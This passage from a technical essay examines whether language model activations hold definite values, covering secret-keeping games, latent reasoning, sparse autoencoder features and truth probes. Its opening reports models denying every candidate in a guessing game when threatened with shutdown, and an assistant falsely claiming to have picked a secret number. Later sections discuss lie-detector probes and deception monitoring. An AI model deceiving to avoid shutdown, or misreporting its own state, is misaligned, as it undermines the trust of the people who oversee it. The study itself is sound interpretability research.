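which is largest at p = 0.2, where it is about 8%. With only 50 games per model, the Hangman scores in the first row are compatible with that. The 26% for GPT-OSS-120B on diagnosis is harder to explain in this way, and so is the 50% that the same model reached with one of the memory systems. To do that well, a model has to favor some candidates over others in the same way in separate copies of the conversation. GPT-OSS-120B had a strong preference for sarcoidosis when asked to reveal its condition, so a shared default may account for some of its passes. This is the possibility that the argument from identical transcripts leaves open.

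The models failed in different ways. In Hangman, GPT-OSS-120B often said yes to several words, while GPT-OSS-20B tended to reject every candidate, including the one it had named in another copy. *Lying to Win* (Marioriyad, Rohban and colleagues, 2026) used a similar test with the game Twenty Questions and counted the rejection of every candidate as deception. None of the models did this without a threat. When the prompt threatened to shut the model down if it lost, Qwen-3-235B rejected every candidate in 42% of games and Gemini-2.5-Flash in about 27%, while GPT-4o never did.

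The charge of deception has some basis in that experiment, because the models had to write down their selected object on every turn, so a denial could contradict a recorded choice. If one of Baldelli and colleagues' public-only agents gave the same pattern of denials, it might not contradict any earlier choice, because the agent may never have made one. A test for deception that uses only the answers can't distinguish these cases.

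### Fair games without a secret

Copying the conversation can reveal whether a model has chosen a secret word, which ordinary play can't. *Multi-Turn Puzzles* (Badola, Simon and colleagues, 2025) asked models to choose a secret noun from a list and answer up to 20 questions about it. A model lost only if an answer contradicted an earlier one. Gemini 2.0 Pro stayed consistent in 95.5% of games, and the cheapest model in the same family in 82.5%. A model could score this well without ever choosing a noun.

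Kocakir and Ugurdag (2026), in *Remembering a Number Without Revealing It*, show that a host without a secret can even be statistically identical to an honest one. They use Bulls and Cows, in which the host thinks of a five-digit number with no repeated digits, giving 27,216 possible secrets. After each guess, the host says how many digits are correct and in the right place, and how many are correct but in the wrong place. If the secret is 50718, for example, the guess 51708 scores three and two.

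Let C be the set of numbers that fit all the answers so far. An honest host has picked one number at random, and given the answers, every number in C is equally likely to be the one. A host with no secret can pick a random member of C on each turn, answer as if that were the secret, and then forget it. For a guess g, both hosts give the answer r with probability

(how many numbers in C would score r for the guess g) / (how many numbers there are in C).

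If 12 of the 20 remaining numbers would give a certain answer, each host gives that answer with probability 0.6. Since this holds on every turn, any given game is as likely with one host as with the other. In simulations, players needed an average of 5.92 guesses against either host. A third host always gave the answer that left the most numbers open. It never contradicted itself either, but players needed an average of 8.37 guesses against it.

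Real assistants may fall well short of this. In November 2026, Kocakir and Ugurdag played five games against ChatGPT's voice mode, which said each time that it had picked a number. It contradicted its earlier answers in all five games, and the first contradiction came between the fourth and seventh turns. In one game, its first six answers ruled out every number except 73685. The player guessed 73685, and ChatGPT replied that two digits were correct. When the player gave up, ChatGPT named a number in four of the games, and each conflicted with most of its answers. In the fifth, it said that it had forgotten.

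These games are a problem for the picture of a shrinking set of objects in superposition. That picture requires every answer to leave at least one candidate, and nothing about a language model guarantees this. After the contradiction in each of the five games, no number fitted the transcript, so there were no candidates left to be in superposition.

### Hidden reasoning as a place for the secret

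Many models now generate hidden reasoning before they reply. Sampling picks the tokens of this reasoning too, so it can contain a choice that differs between runs. Whether that choice carries over to later turns depends on whether the system keeps the reasoning in context. In November 2025, Baldelli and colleagues asked Gemini 3 to host a game of Hangman. The summary of its reasoning showed that it had decided on "GALAXY", and it displayed six blanks. The player then asked whether there was an A. This time the summary gave the secret as "JUNGLE", and Gemini replied that there was no A. The model seems to have had a definite word in each turn, but the word changed because the first was no longer in its context.

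When a system keeps the model's reasoning, two runs with the same visible conversation can be in different states. The argument from identical transcripts then has to cover all the tokens the model processes, including those the user never sees. According to Kocakir and Ugurdag, newer Claude models keep their earlier reasoning by default, and OpenAI lets developers pass it back to the model. Keeping the reasoning preserves a secret choice only if the model wrote it down. Serving systems also store intermediate results for earlier tokens, but these depend only on the tokens and the weights, so they can't preserve a choice the model never put into words.

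In Baldelli and colleagues' experiments, keeping the model's full reasoning took up about ten times as much context as keeping short private notes, which worked about as well. In Kocakir and Ugurdag's design, separate software, rather than the model, draws the number, scores the guesses and publishes a cryptographic fingerprint of the number before the first guess. At the end, the player can check that the revealed number matches the fingerprint. A match establishes that a secret existed from the start, which consistent play alone cannot establish.

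### Probability distributions as values

A state that doesn't select one candidate may still encode which candidates remain possible and how likely each one is. This is candidate superposition, the encoding of several possible values of one variable in the same activation vector. (Feature superposition is a different phenomenon, in which separate features share dimensions.) Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds say they don't mean to imply that the model explicitly represents the candidates in twenty questions. The transcript determines which objects still fit, whether or not the network computes them.

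Research on *belief-state geometry* provides some of the clearest evidence that networks can encode several candidates at once. Suppose someone picks one of two coins at random and tosses it repeatedly. Coin A lands heads 80% of the time and coin B 20%. After one head, the probability that the coin is A is 0.8/(0.8 + 0.2) = 0.8. After a second head, it is 0.64/(0.64 + 0.04) ≈ 0.94. If the second toss is tails instead, it returns to 0.5. To predict the next toss, an observer needs to track only this probability.

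The same idea works for a source whose hidden state changes over time. If b(i) is the probability that the source is in state i, and the observer then sees the symbol x, the new probability of state j is

b′(j) = Σᵢ b(i) P(x, j | i) / Σᵢ Σₖ b(i) P(x, k | i),

where P(x, j | i) is the chance that a source in state i produces x and moves to state j. The list of probabilities b is called a belief state. With three hidden states, every belief state is a point in a triangle. The corners stand for certainty about one state, and the center stands for equal probabilities.

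In 2024, Adam Shai and colleagues trained small transformers to predict the output of sources like this, showing them only the symbols, not the hidden states. They then found a linear map from the activation vectors to the triangle, and its outputs closely matched the belief states of an ideal observer. For one source, these belief states form an intricate fractal, and the same pattern appeared in the activations.

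Many of these vectors have no definite value for "the state the source is in". They appear to have one for "the probability of each state", but that is a different feature, since knowing that the chances are even doesn't tell you which coin is on the table.

Every mixture has its own point in the triangle, whereas on the circle of days of the week, the average of two days can look like a third. An even mixture of two corners of the triangle, for example, lies halfway along one edge. A network that stores mixtures as weighted averages needs n − 1 dimensions to keep all mixtures of n candidates apart. Three hidden states therefore need two dimensions, but the seven days of the week need six, so a plane is too small for them.

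### Continuous chains of thought

Language models often solve problems by writing out intermediate steps, known as a chain of thought. At each step, the model computes probabilities for many possible tokens, but only the selected token goes back in as input. Take the problem "Every lorp is a mib and a tosk. Every mib is a fenn. Ada is a lorp. Is Ada a fenn or a quill?" A written solution has to go from "lorp" to either "mib" or "tosk", and "tosk" is a dead end.

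In a *continuous* or *latent* chain of thought, the model passes a vector to the next step, and this vector doesn't have to correspond to any single word. The method called Soft Thinking uses a weighted average of token vectors,

ẽ = Σₖ pₖ eₖ,

where eₖ is the input vector of token k and pₖ its probability. If "mib" has a probability of 0.6 and "tosk" 0.4, the next input is 0.6 times the vector for "mib" plus 0.4 times the vector for "tosk". This requires no extra training. Another method, Coconut, feeds the model's final-layer activation vector back in as the next input. It does require training, during which these latent thoughts gradually replace written steps. The hope for both methods is that a model can follow several paths at once and commit to one only at the end.

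In *The Illusion of Superposition?*, Rizvi-Martel, Rabusseau and Mosbach (2026) examined whether models do this. They first applied Soft Thinking to ordinary models solving mathematics problems. At every fiftieth step, they replaced the mixed input with the vector of its most likely token and compared the results. In QwQ-32B, the two versions had an average cosine similarity of 0.996, where 1 means two vectors point in the same direction. The logit lens predictions from the middle layers were also nearly the same. They concluded that the mixture collapses to a single token early in the network.

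However, the inputs were already close to single tokens, as Rizvi-Martel and colleagues acknowledge. Entropy measures how evenly the weights are spread. It is 0 for a single token and 0.69 nats for an even mixture of two. The average was 0.18 nats in QwQ-32B and 0.10 in the smaller Qwen2-1.5B. A mixture of two tokens with an entropy of 0.10 nats is about 98% one token and 2% the other, so replacing it with the dominant token should make little difference in any network.

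They also ran a fairer test, in which the 3, 10 or 15 most likely tokens all had equal weight. The predictions in the middle layers still came close to those for the most likely token alone. This is stronger evidence, and somewhat surprising, because nothing in an even mixture marks which token was the most likely. That information would have to come from the rest of the text. With three equally weighted tokens, QwQ-32B did worse than with ordinary reasoning. It solved 94.0% of the problems in one benchmark, compared with 97.1%, and its solutions were about 25% longer.

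Even this test measures what the model predicts next, which can differ from what its state encodes. The next token may well be a period after both "Ada is a mib" and "Ada is a tosk". A state that encoded both possibilities would then predict the period with confidence, and the logit lens would show no trace of the second possibility. Detecting it would require a readout for the candidates themselves, or changing one of them and measuring the effect on later steps.

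### When removing the thoughts matters

Rizvi-Martel and colleagues then used Coconut to fine-tune four existing language models, with 124 million to 1.7 billion parameters, on puzzles like the one about Ada. They compared the models' accuracy with and without the latent thoughts. Removing the thoughts lowered accuracy by at most 1 percentage point, and GPT-2 scored 99.0% either way. Under the logit lens, the final answer dominated from the first thought onward, whereas a model trained to write out its reasoning went through the intermediate steps in order. The fine-tuned models appear to have found a shortcut from the question to the answer that doesn't involve a search.

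Networks trained from scratch behaved differently. In one run of a two-layer network, removing the thoughts lowered accuracy from 94.5% to 13.8%. Averaged over three runs, accuracy fell from 96.0% to 30.9%. Under the logit lens, the correct next step had the most weight, but the dead ends still had a substantial share. In the example, "mib" would come first and "tosk" would still be present.

The fall in accuracy shows that these networks depend on their thoughts, but a network that followed one path at a time would depend on them too. The fall may also overstate this dependence. The networks learned to output the first item on the path after one thought, the second after two, and so on. Without any thoughts, a network may output the wrong item even if it could have computed the last one.

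The evidence for several candidates therefore has to come from the logit lens. Averages over many puzzles can mislead, because a network that represented only "mib" in 70% of puzzles and only "tosk" in the other 30% would produce the same average as one that always represented both. But Rizvi-Martel and colleagues also found that predictions had higher entropy at latent thoughts than at written steps, which suggests that individual states were spread over several candidates.

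Network width also mattered. Two-layer networks with 768 dimensions solved nearly all the puzzles. With 64 dimensions, accuracy was about 65%, and removing the thoughts hardly lowered it. We would expect this if the network has to keep many candidates apart, since each puzzle involves about 28 items, but narrow networks are also worse at other things.

In *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought*, Li, Bai and colleagues (2026) found more signs that fine-tuned models use their thoughts. They studied Coconut and a related method, CODI, which trains a model's latent thoughts to match the internal states of a model that writes out its reasoning. Each model had six thoughts, and they replaced one at a time with a vector of zeros. This changed the answer to arithmetic problems in 10–20% of cases or more for several models, while the rate on common-sense questions was mostly below 10%. These figures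 aren't directly comparable with the loss of at most 1 point in the puzzles, because they include wrong answers that became right and because the models didn't receive vectors of zeros in training.

Li, Bai and colleagues also tested whether the thoughts keep both answers to a yes-or-no question open. They chose questions to which a model sometimes answered yes and sometimes no, and measured the support for each answer after every thought. Their score is the smaller of the two probabilities,

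min(p_yes, p_no),

which is 0.5 when the answers are evenly matched and 0 when the model is certain of one. They obtained the probabilities in two ways. One readout scored "yes" and "no" as completions of a fixed answer template, and it gave low scores from the first thought onward, as if the model had already decided. The other placed the thought's vector in a separate prompt and read off the next-token probabilities. It gave much higher scores until the last thought, when they dropped.

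Li, Bai and colleagues conclude that the model's output favours one answer early, while its internal state keeps the other available until late. That may be right, but a vector with no information about the answer, placed in a neutral prompt, might also produce an even split between "yes" and "no". The answer would then be undefined for that vector rather than uncommitted. To tell these cases apart, an experimenter could remove whatever supports "no" from an early thought and let the model continue. If this made "no" a less common final answer, and removing a random direction did not, then the early thought had kept "no" available.

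## Reading values when features share dimensions

A language model with 4,096 dimensions at each position may need to represent far more than 4,096 features. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) showed how a network can store more features than it has dimensions by letting the features' directions overlap. This is feature superposition, which is distinct from candidate superposition.

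Like Engels and colleagues, they treat an activation vector as a sum over features, in which each feature i contributes its value xᵢ times its direction Wᵢ. A space with m dimensions has room for only m directions at right angles to one another, but the number that can be *almost* at right angles grows exponentially with m. Because these directions overlap slightly, one active feature makes others look slightly active, an effect called interference.

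Elhage and colleagues studied small networks that squeeze n feature values into m dimensions and then try to rebuild them:

h = Wx, y = ReLU(Wᵀh + b),

where the columns of W are the feature directions and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. They trained networks with five features and two dimensions. When most features were active at once, the network stored the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four features as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five as a pentagon. Overlap costs less when features are rare, because they seldom interfere with each other.

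Later work describes when a network drops features and when it overlaps them. *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026) distinguishes networks that represent at most m features, which need no overlap, from those that represent more than m but still drop some. In similar models, *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (2025) reports that the length of a feature's direction is nearly always close to 1 or 0, and that frequent features tend to have longer directions. If the length is 0, the network's output for that feature is max(bᵢ, 0) for every input. The feature's value is then undefined in the activation, although the output is still a number.

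Networks can also compute with overlapping features. Adler, Alistarh and Shavit (2025), in *Towards Combinatorial Interpretability of Neural Computation*, trained small networks on logical formulas and found that each feature had a code, a set of neurons that it partly shared with other features. Small overlaps add noise but leave the result approximately correct. However, a network has room for a limited number of codes, and it can become inaccurate when a formula needs more.

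### Three directions in a plane

Take three features whose directions have length 1 and lie 120° apart in a plane:

d₁ = (1, 0), d₂ = (−0.5, 0.87), d₃ = (−0.5, −0.87).

If feature 1 has the value 1 and the others are 0, the activation vector is d₁. Its dot products with the three directions are 1, −0.5 and −0.5. The two negative numbers are interference, and a ReLU sets them to 0, which leaves the correct values (1, 0, 0).

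If features 1 and 2 are both 1 and feature 3 is 0, the vector is (0.5, 0.87), and the dot products are 0.5, 0.5 and −1. After the ReLU, the reading is (0.5, 0.5, 0), which has the right features at half their strength. A different readout could correct the strength, but no readout can recover the values in every case. The three directions sum to zero, so adding the same amount to all three values leaves the vector unchanged. For example, (2, 2, 1) produces the same vector as (1, 1, 0), so any readout gives the same answer for both and must be wrong about at least one. Later layers can't distinguish them from this vector either.

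In the same way, (1, 1, 1) and (0, 0, 0) both produce the zero vector. In the opposite pairs that Elhage and colleagues found, two features present at equal strength also cancel out, giving the same vector as when neither is present.

In a toy model, the experimenters supply the feature values, so they know whether the input was (1, 1, 0) or (2, 2, 1). Nobody supplies these values for a language model, so a claim that the third feature is 0 rather than 1 in this state needs a reason beyond the vector itself.

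Sparsity might help us choose between sets of feature values that give the same vector. If few features are active at a time, it makes sense to prefer (1, 1, 0), which uses two features, over (2, 2, 1), which uses three. But if values can be negative, (0, 0, −1) gives the same vector using only one. A value of −1 makes sense for sentiment, but not for how strongly a text mentions Paris. So the sparsest explanation depends on which features can be negative, which the vector doesn't determine.

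### When the sparsest solution is unique

*From Sparse Solutions of Systems of Equations to Sparse Modeling of Signals* (Bruckstein, Donoho and Elad, 2009) reviews results from signal processing on when a sparse explanation is the only one. If the feature directions are the columns of a matrix D, then h = Dx. A set of directions is linearly dependent if some weighted sum of them, with weights that aren't all zero, equals zero. The *spark* of D is the size of the smallest linearly dependent set of its columns. For the three directions in the plane, the spark is 3.

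The theorem, due to Donoho and Elad, concerns a solution x with k active features. If

k < spark(D)/2,

then no other solution has k or fewer. In other words, every set of 2k directions has to be linearly independent. The proof is short:

1. Suppose x and y both produce h, and each has at most k active features.
2. Then D(x − y) = 0, and x − y has at most 2k nonzero entries.
3. If x and y differ, those entries are the weights of a linearly dependent set of at most 2k directions, which contradicts the assumption.

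The condition can't be weakened, because if it fails, some vector has at least two solutions with k or fewer active features (PlanetMath, *uniqueness of a sparse solution*). In the plane, the theorem covers only k = 1. It guarantees that (0, 0, −1) is the only explanation with one active feature, but gives no guarantee for (1, 1, 0).

The result is much more useful in high dimensions. The spark of a matrix with n rows can be as large as n + 1, and random directions reach this maximum with probability 1. In a space of 768 dimensions, a solution with 384 or fewer active features would then be the only such solution, even if the dictionary contained a million directions. So sharing dimensions doesn't by itself make the features' values indeterminate.

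To use the theorem, the defender has to assume that the activation really is a sum of fixed directions with nothing left over, that few enough features are active, and that we know the right directions. Curved features such as the circle of weekdays already strain the first assumption. The condition on the directions is also hard to check. Computing the spark is NP-hard, as *Enforcing Orderedness to Improve Feature Consistency* (2025) points out, so researchers often use the *coherence* μ instead, the largest overlap between any two directions (the absolute value of their cosine similarity). A solution is unique if

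k < ½(1 + 1/μ).

This test is easy to compute but much weaker. With m directions in n dimensions, μ is at least √((m − n)/(n(m − 1))). For 16,384 directions in 768 dimensions, the bound is 0.035, so the test can't guarantee uniqueness for more than 14 active features. Sparse autoencoders of that size often use 64 active features.

Small errors also matter when two directions are close. Two directions 5° apart are linearly independent, so they satisfy the theorem, but the vector for the first feature at 1 is only 0.087 away from the vector for the second at 1. An error of less than 1% of the squared length can turn one into the other.

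A related theorem covers the directions themselves. *On the uniqueness and stability of dictionaries* (2016) describes results showing that the data determine the whole dictionary, apart from the order and scale of its directions, if the spark condition holds and the combinations of active features are varied enough. *Position* (2025), which argues that interpretability research should prioritize consistent features, applies this to sparse autoencoders. Researchers can test the resulting prediction that, under similar conditions, any two autoencoders trained on the same data with a fixed number of active features and minimal error will learn the same dictionary.

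### What a sparse autoencoder's zeros mean

A sparse autoencoder has to find both the directions and the values. Its encoder computes a list of activations f from the vector h, and its decoder uses them to rebuild the vector:

f = σ(W_enc h + b_enc), ĥ = W_dec f + b_dec.

Each entry of f belongs to a *latent*, a learned unit with its own direction in W_dec. Researchers hope that latents correspond to the network's features, but this is a hypothesis. Training minimizes the error plus a penalty for using many latents:

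‖h − ĥ‖² + λS(f).

In the oldest version, σ is a ReLU and S(f) is the sum of the activations, known as the L1 penalty. TopK autoencoders have no such penalty and keep only the k largest activations, setting the rest to zero. In the JumpReLU version, each latent has a learned threshold and outputs zero below it.

If an autoencoder with a ReLU and an L1 penalty had the three directions in the plane, it couldn't use (0, 0, −1), because its activations are never negative. The penalty would be lower for (1, 1, 0), whose activations sum to 2, than for (2, 2, 1), whose activations sum to 5. But the autoencoder also learns its directions. A fourth latent pointing opposite to d₃ could produce the same vector with a single activation of 1, so adding it would reduce the average penalty if features 1 and 2 often occur together.

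*Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with three colors and three shapes. A small dictionary might have six latents, one for each color and one for each shape, and use two of them for a blue square. A larger one might have nine latents, one for each combination of color and shape. It would use only one latent for a blue square and would have none for blue alone.

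Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026), in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, say that a zero in a TopK autoencoder can be clearly interpreted as the absence of a concept. That is the intended interpretation, but training doesn't guarantee it. If k is 64, the latent with the 65th-largest activation is set to zero, although it might have stayed active on a vector where fewer latents had larger activations. A latent can also be zero when its concept is present, because a different latent represents the concept.

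### Absorption and splitting

Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, found a clear example of this in Gemma-2-2B. One latent at layer 3 seemed to detect words that start with S. It was active on most such words but not on "short", which activated a more specific latent instead.

The specific latent's direction overlapped with a linear probe's direction for "starts with S", though only about a fifth as much as the main latent's did. But it was about five times as active, so it added a similar amount of the "starts with S" direction. Chanin and colleagues asked the model for the first letter of "short" and set individual latents to zero. Removing the specific latent hurt the model's answer far more than removing any other. After they took the probe's direction out of that latent, removing it had no significant effect. The model's state therefore contained the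 information that "short" starts with S, and the model used it, so the zero on the main latent was a fault of the dictionary.

This is called *feature absorption*, and the sparsity penalty explains it. Whenever "short" appears, so does "starts with S". If an autoencoder represents them with separate latents, each with an activation of 1, the L1 penalty is 2. If it combines them in one latent, the penalty is only √2 ≈ 1.41, assuming the two directions are at right angles and every latent's direction has length 1. The reconstruction is perfect either way, so training favors the combined latent, and the general "starts with S" latent stops activating on "short".

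Absorption doesn't depend on feature superposition. Chanin and colleagues reproduced it with four orthogonal features in a 50-dimensional space, where the features don't interfere and their values are easy to read. The autoencoder recovered all four features when they occurred independently. But when a specific feature occurred only alongside a more general one, the general feature's latent was inactive whenever the specific feature was present.

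To measure how common absorption is, they looked for words whose first letter a linear probe identified correctly but which did not activate the main latents for that letter. They counted a case only if one other latent clearly had the largest effect on the model's answer and pointed partly in the probe's direction. The absorption rate is the number of these cases divided by the number of words the probe correctly identified as starting with the letter. They found absorption in every autoencoder they tested, including hundreds of public ones, and it was more common in autoencoders with more latents or with fewer active at a time. They chose the cutoffs by inspecting examples by hand, but the measure probably underestimates absorption because it misses cases where several latents absorb the feature together.

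*Feature splitting* is less troublesome than absorption. In one autoencoder, Chanin and colleagues found a latent for words that start with a lowercase l and another for those that start with a capital L. Neither covers "starts with L", but we can recover that concept by checking whether either is active. In Wilson's terms, the dictionary has latents for two determinates and none for the determinable. With absorption, we might have to check a latent for every common word that starts with the letter. Someone monitoring a model with a "deception" latent would have to know which special cases other latents had absorbed.

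### Dictionaries of different sizes

Leask and colleagues compared GPT-2 autoencoders that had between 768 and 98,304 latents. They inserted latents from a larger autoencoder into a smaller one and measured the error. If the error fell, the latent added information the smaller autoencoder lacked, and if it rose, the smaller autoencoder already contained much of the same information.

Both kinds were common. Of the 1,536 latents in the second-smallest dictionary, 657 had no close counterpart in the smallest. One of them responds to the phrase "make sure", and the most similar latents in the smallest dictionary had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3. The smallest dictionary has no entry for this feature, so it gives the feature no value rather than a value of zero.

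Researchers trained a second autoencoder on the directions of a dictionary with 49,152 latents to test whether large dictionaries contain combinations of simpler features. The latent for Albert Einstein broke down into parts for scientists, famous people, Germany and words that start with a capital E, among others. Given descriptions of the parts, a language model picked the right latent from five options 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. However, the parts explained only 55% of the variance in the directions, so they may not fully account for many of the latents.

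Whether "scientist" is active in a sentence about Einstein can therefore depend on the size of the dictionary. Leask and colleagues recommend choosing the size to suit the task.

### Dictionaries trained with different seeds

An autoencoder's size is a deliberate choice, but the random seed that sets its initial weights is not supposed to matter. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained pairs of autoencoders that differed only in this seed. They matched each latent in one with a latent in the other and called a pair shared if both its encoder and decoder directions had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. By this test, the two dictionaries shared 42% of their latents for Pythia 160M and 30% for the larger Llama 3 8B. The test is lenient in one respect, because it accepts directions up to about 46° apart.

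Latents found in only one dictionary can still look meaningful. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description predicted its activity well. Its closest match in the other dictionary responded to short fragments inside longer words. Across nine dictionaries trained with different seeds, about 35% of the latents in a typical dictionary appeared in none of the other eight.

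Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues trained 96 autoencoders on GPT-2 for *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026), each with 16,384 latents, of which 64 were active at a time. About 52% of the latents were stable, meaning that they reappeared in at least 95% of the other runs, and about 10% were unstable, reappearing in at most 5%. This is more agreement between runs than Paulo and Belrose found, but the model was different and only the decoder directions had to match. More training helped only up to a point, and about 8% of latents were still unstable after 10 billion tokens.

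Removing the stable latents also damaged the reconstruction and the model's predictions much more than removing four times as many unstable ones. The unstable latents tended to respond to punctuation or fragments of words. When Gerasimov and colleagues repeated the experiment on a GPT-2 with random weights, the share of stable latents was far smaller, so stability seems to reflect something the trained network has learned.

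They suggest that many unstable latents come from groups of features crowded into a few dimensions. To test this, they built artificial data with 100 features in 32 dimensions and put 20 of the features in a single plane. Different runs found the other 80 almost every time, but found the ones in the plane only about a quarter of the time. The spark theorem helps explain why. Any three directions in a plane are linearly dependent, so the theorem applies only when at most one feature is active, and these data had eight active at a time, including 1.6 from the plane on average. *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) also links a feature's stability to how crowded its surroundings are.

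In GPT-2, the unstable latents from one run spanned much the same subspace as those from another. Some of this overlap is unavoidable, because the subspaces have an effective dimension of about 60% of the whole space. But a classifier trained to pick out unstable latents in one run worked almost as well on other runs, which suggests that they come from a particular region. If so, different dictionaries can capture the same part of an activation vector in this region but divide it among features differently. The individual features there would have no determinate values, although the vector's position in the region would be determinate. Gerasimov and colleagues caution that they have not shown that every unstable latent arises this way.

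### Agreement on a single activation vector

Features with matching directions can still have different values. Nelson and colleagues prove that, for some dictionaries, two encoders can reconstruct the data equally well and still activate different latents on the same vector. They therefore measured agreement on individual vectors by dividing the number of latents active in both autoencoders by the number active in at least one. The result was 0.40 for TopK autoencoders on Pythia-160M. Each autoencoder used 40 latents per vector, so about 23 of the 40 matched.

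They also proved that two autoencoders must learn nearly the same directions and values if their errors are low, the features occur in varied enough combinations, and the directions of features that occur together are close enough to perpendicular. To come closer to meeting these conditions, they allowed negative activations, penalized overlapping directions, and used an encoder that refines its output in several steps. On artificial data with random directions, agreement rose from 0.11 with an ordinary TopK autoencoder to 0.997 with these changes.

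On Pythia's activations, the same design reached only 0.375, slightly below the ordinary autoencoder, even though its reconstructions were more accurate. Nelson and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of training it. Another possibility is that real activations aren't sums of a few fixed directions, in which case better training wouldn't be enough. A simpler version that just allowed negative activations reached 0.63.

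Researchers can also get more agreement by accepting a larger error. In Gerasimov and colleagues' comparison, 81% of latents were stable in an autoencoder with an L1 penalty and about 62 active latents, compared with 52% in the TopK version. But the L1 autoencoder explained 83% of the variance in the activations, compared with 89% for the TopK version.

Agreement between runs also doesn't show that the values are right. Absorption lowers the training loss, so independent runs are likely to produce the same error. If the "starts with S" latent appeared in every run and failed to activate on "short" each time, it would look stable in a comparison between seeds. Chanin and colleagues discovered the error only because they had a probe for the first letter and could test which latents the model's answer depended on.

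## Probe directions whose meaning changes during a conversation

A probe stays fixed after training, but the activations it reads change with every turn of a conversation. If its reading changes, the value of the feature may have changed, or the probe direction may now mean something different. Similarly, if the figure for coffee in a shop's price spreadsheet goes from 10 to 12, the shop may have raised the price, or someone may have switched the column from pounds to dollars. Checking the other products helps distinguish the two, since a new currency would change all the figures.

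### Factuality on opposite day

In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) studied such changes in Google's Gemma 3 27B. They wrote yes-or-no questions about basic science and about the model itself, such as "Can sound travel through the vacuum of space?" They followed each question once with "Yes" and once with "No", and recorded the activation vector at the answer. They then trained a linear probe on these vectors to separate factual answers from non-factual ones. Because they supplied both answers, the probe could score even an answer that the model would never give.

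They summarize the scores for a set of questions with a margin:

margin = Σᵢ [φ(qᵢ, aᵢ⁺) − φ(qᵢ, aᵢ⁻)],

where qᵢ is a question, aᵢ⁺ its factual answer, aᵢ⁻ the other answer, and φ the probe's score before it is squeezed into the range from 0 to 1. If the factual answer scores 2 and the other −1, the question adds 3 to the margin. If the scores trade places, it adds −3. A conversation that raises or lowers both scores equally has no effect. Since the margin is a sum, a few strong reversals can make it negative even if most answers keep their order.

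The first test used a scripted three-turn chat. The user said it was opposite day and asked for the opposite of every real answer, and the model's lines then included the claim that the Earth is larger than the sun. After this, the probe scored non-factual answers to new science questions above factual ones. A probe for ethical answers also reversed.

This doesn't show that Gemma changed its view of sound in space, because the probe may track the answer the user has asked for rather than the factual one. In an ordinary chat these are the same, so the training examples can't distinguish them. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) demonstrates this ambiguity with a game in which a model should report a secret bit (0 or 1) to an ally and the opposite bit to a rival. On ally trials, the true bit and the required answer are the same, so training on either produces the same probe. On rival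 trials they are opposites, so the probe's AUROCs for the two must add up to 1. In a Gemma 2 model trained to play the game, a probe fitted on ally trials had an AUROC of 0.006 for the true bit on rival trials, and therefore 0.994 for the required answer. A probe fitted on both kinds of trial scored 1.000 for the true bit, so the bit could still be decoded.

Lampinen and colleagues used a similar remedy. For their remaining experiments, they trained the probe on both ordinary and opposite-day examples, so that it had to use a direction that doesn't reverse under the opposite-day instruction.

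### Answers that flip during a conversation

They then replayed two longer conversations as though Gemma had written the model's side. One, published in 2024, is about whether the model is conscious. In the other, the model describes the spiritual power of chakras and ends up calling itself a god. The margin for general questions stayed roughly the same throughout both, but the margin for questions about the conversation's topic became negative, even with the more robust probe.

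Gemma's own answers changed in much the same way. The table gives the percentage it got right.

| Questions | No conversation | Opposite day | Consciousness | Chakras |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General facts | 99.0 | 11.8 | 95.0 | 95.0 |
| The model's identity | 90.0 | 26.7 | 86.7 | 63.3 |
| Consciousness | 86.4 | 45.5 | 36.4 | – |
| Chakras | 77.8 | – | – | 0 |

Nobody can check the answer to "Do you experience qualia?" (subjective conscious experiences), so the chakras conversation is the clearer test. A probe with a third class for "neither" might suit questions that can't be checked better.

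The result didn't depend on who had written the model's lines. The margin flipped in a similar way when Lampinen and colleagues held the consciousness conversation with Gemma itself, following the original user's messages as closely as they could. In a scripted argument between two copies of a model, one claiming to be conscious and the other denying it, the margin soon swung back and forth depending on which copy was speaking. Adding an exchange in which the model criticizes its earlier replies to the chakras conversation moved the margin back considerably, but not above zero.

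Fiction changed the readings far less than the conversations did. They hardly changed after Gemma's side of the chat contained a science fiction story about a civilization inside the sun. They changed somewhat more after a story in which a language model named Gemma becomes conscious.

The general questions correspond to the other products in the shop. Their scores held up, so the direction can't have reversed its meaning for every statement. If its meaning changed, it changed only for statements about the topic.

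### Three explanations for the flip

- **The model's value changed.** The direction tracks what the model treats as true, and the conversation changed what that is. Other good truth probes should then flip too, and the model should defend the new claims and reason from them.
- **The direction encodes something else**, such as the answer that suits the current role. The reading should then follow the role, and a probe trained on examples where role and truth come apart shouldn't flip.
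- **No feature of factuality exists independently of context.** Training on more contexts should then help in those contexts, but the probe should keep failing in new ones.

Lampinen and colleagues favor role-play as the explanation, and the two-sided argument supports it. A changed value could produce the same swings, but it would have to change back every time the other side spoke. The difference between stories and conversations also supports role-play, although the two also differed in content.

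The role explanation has to account for the opposite-day examples in the probe's training data, which already separate truth from the answer the user requested. But those examples don't separate truth from what the *speaker* takes to be true, because someone playing opposite day knows the right answer and reverses it. The character in the chakras conversation sincerely gets it wrong. A direction that tracks the speaker's apparent beliefs would therefore still separate true from false answers in the opposite-day examples, but flip in the chakras conversation.

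von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, tested whether a probe can avoid following a character's beliefs. They had models play 15 characters, including a flat-earther and a medieval physician, and then placed true and false answers after the same character prompt. Several earlier probes did worse than chance. A new probe, which they trained on simple facts and on questions where the instructions demanded the wrong answer, reached an AUROC of 0.976 in Llama 3.3 70B. It never fell below 0.900 in two Gemma models, one of them the Gemma 3 27B that Lampinen and colleagues studied. In Llama, it also ignored a character's private belief that 7 × 6 = 13.

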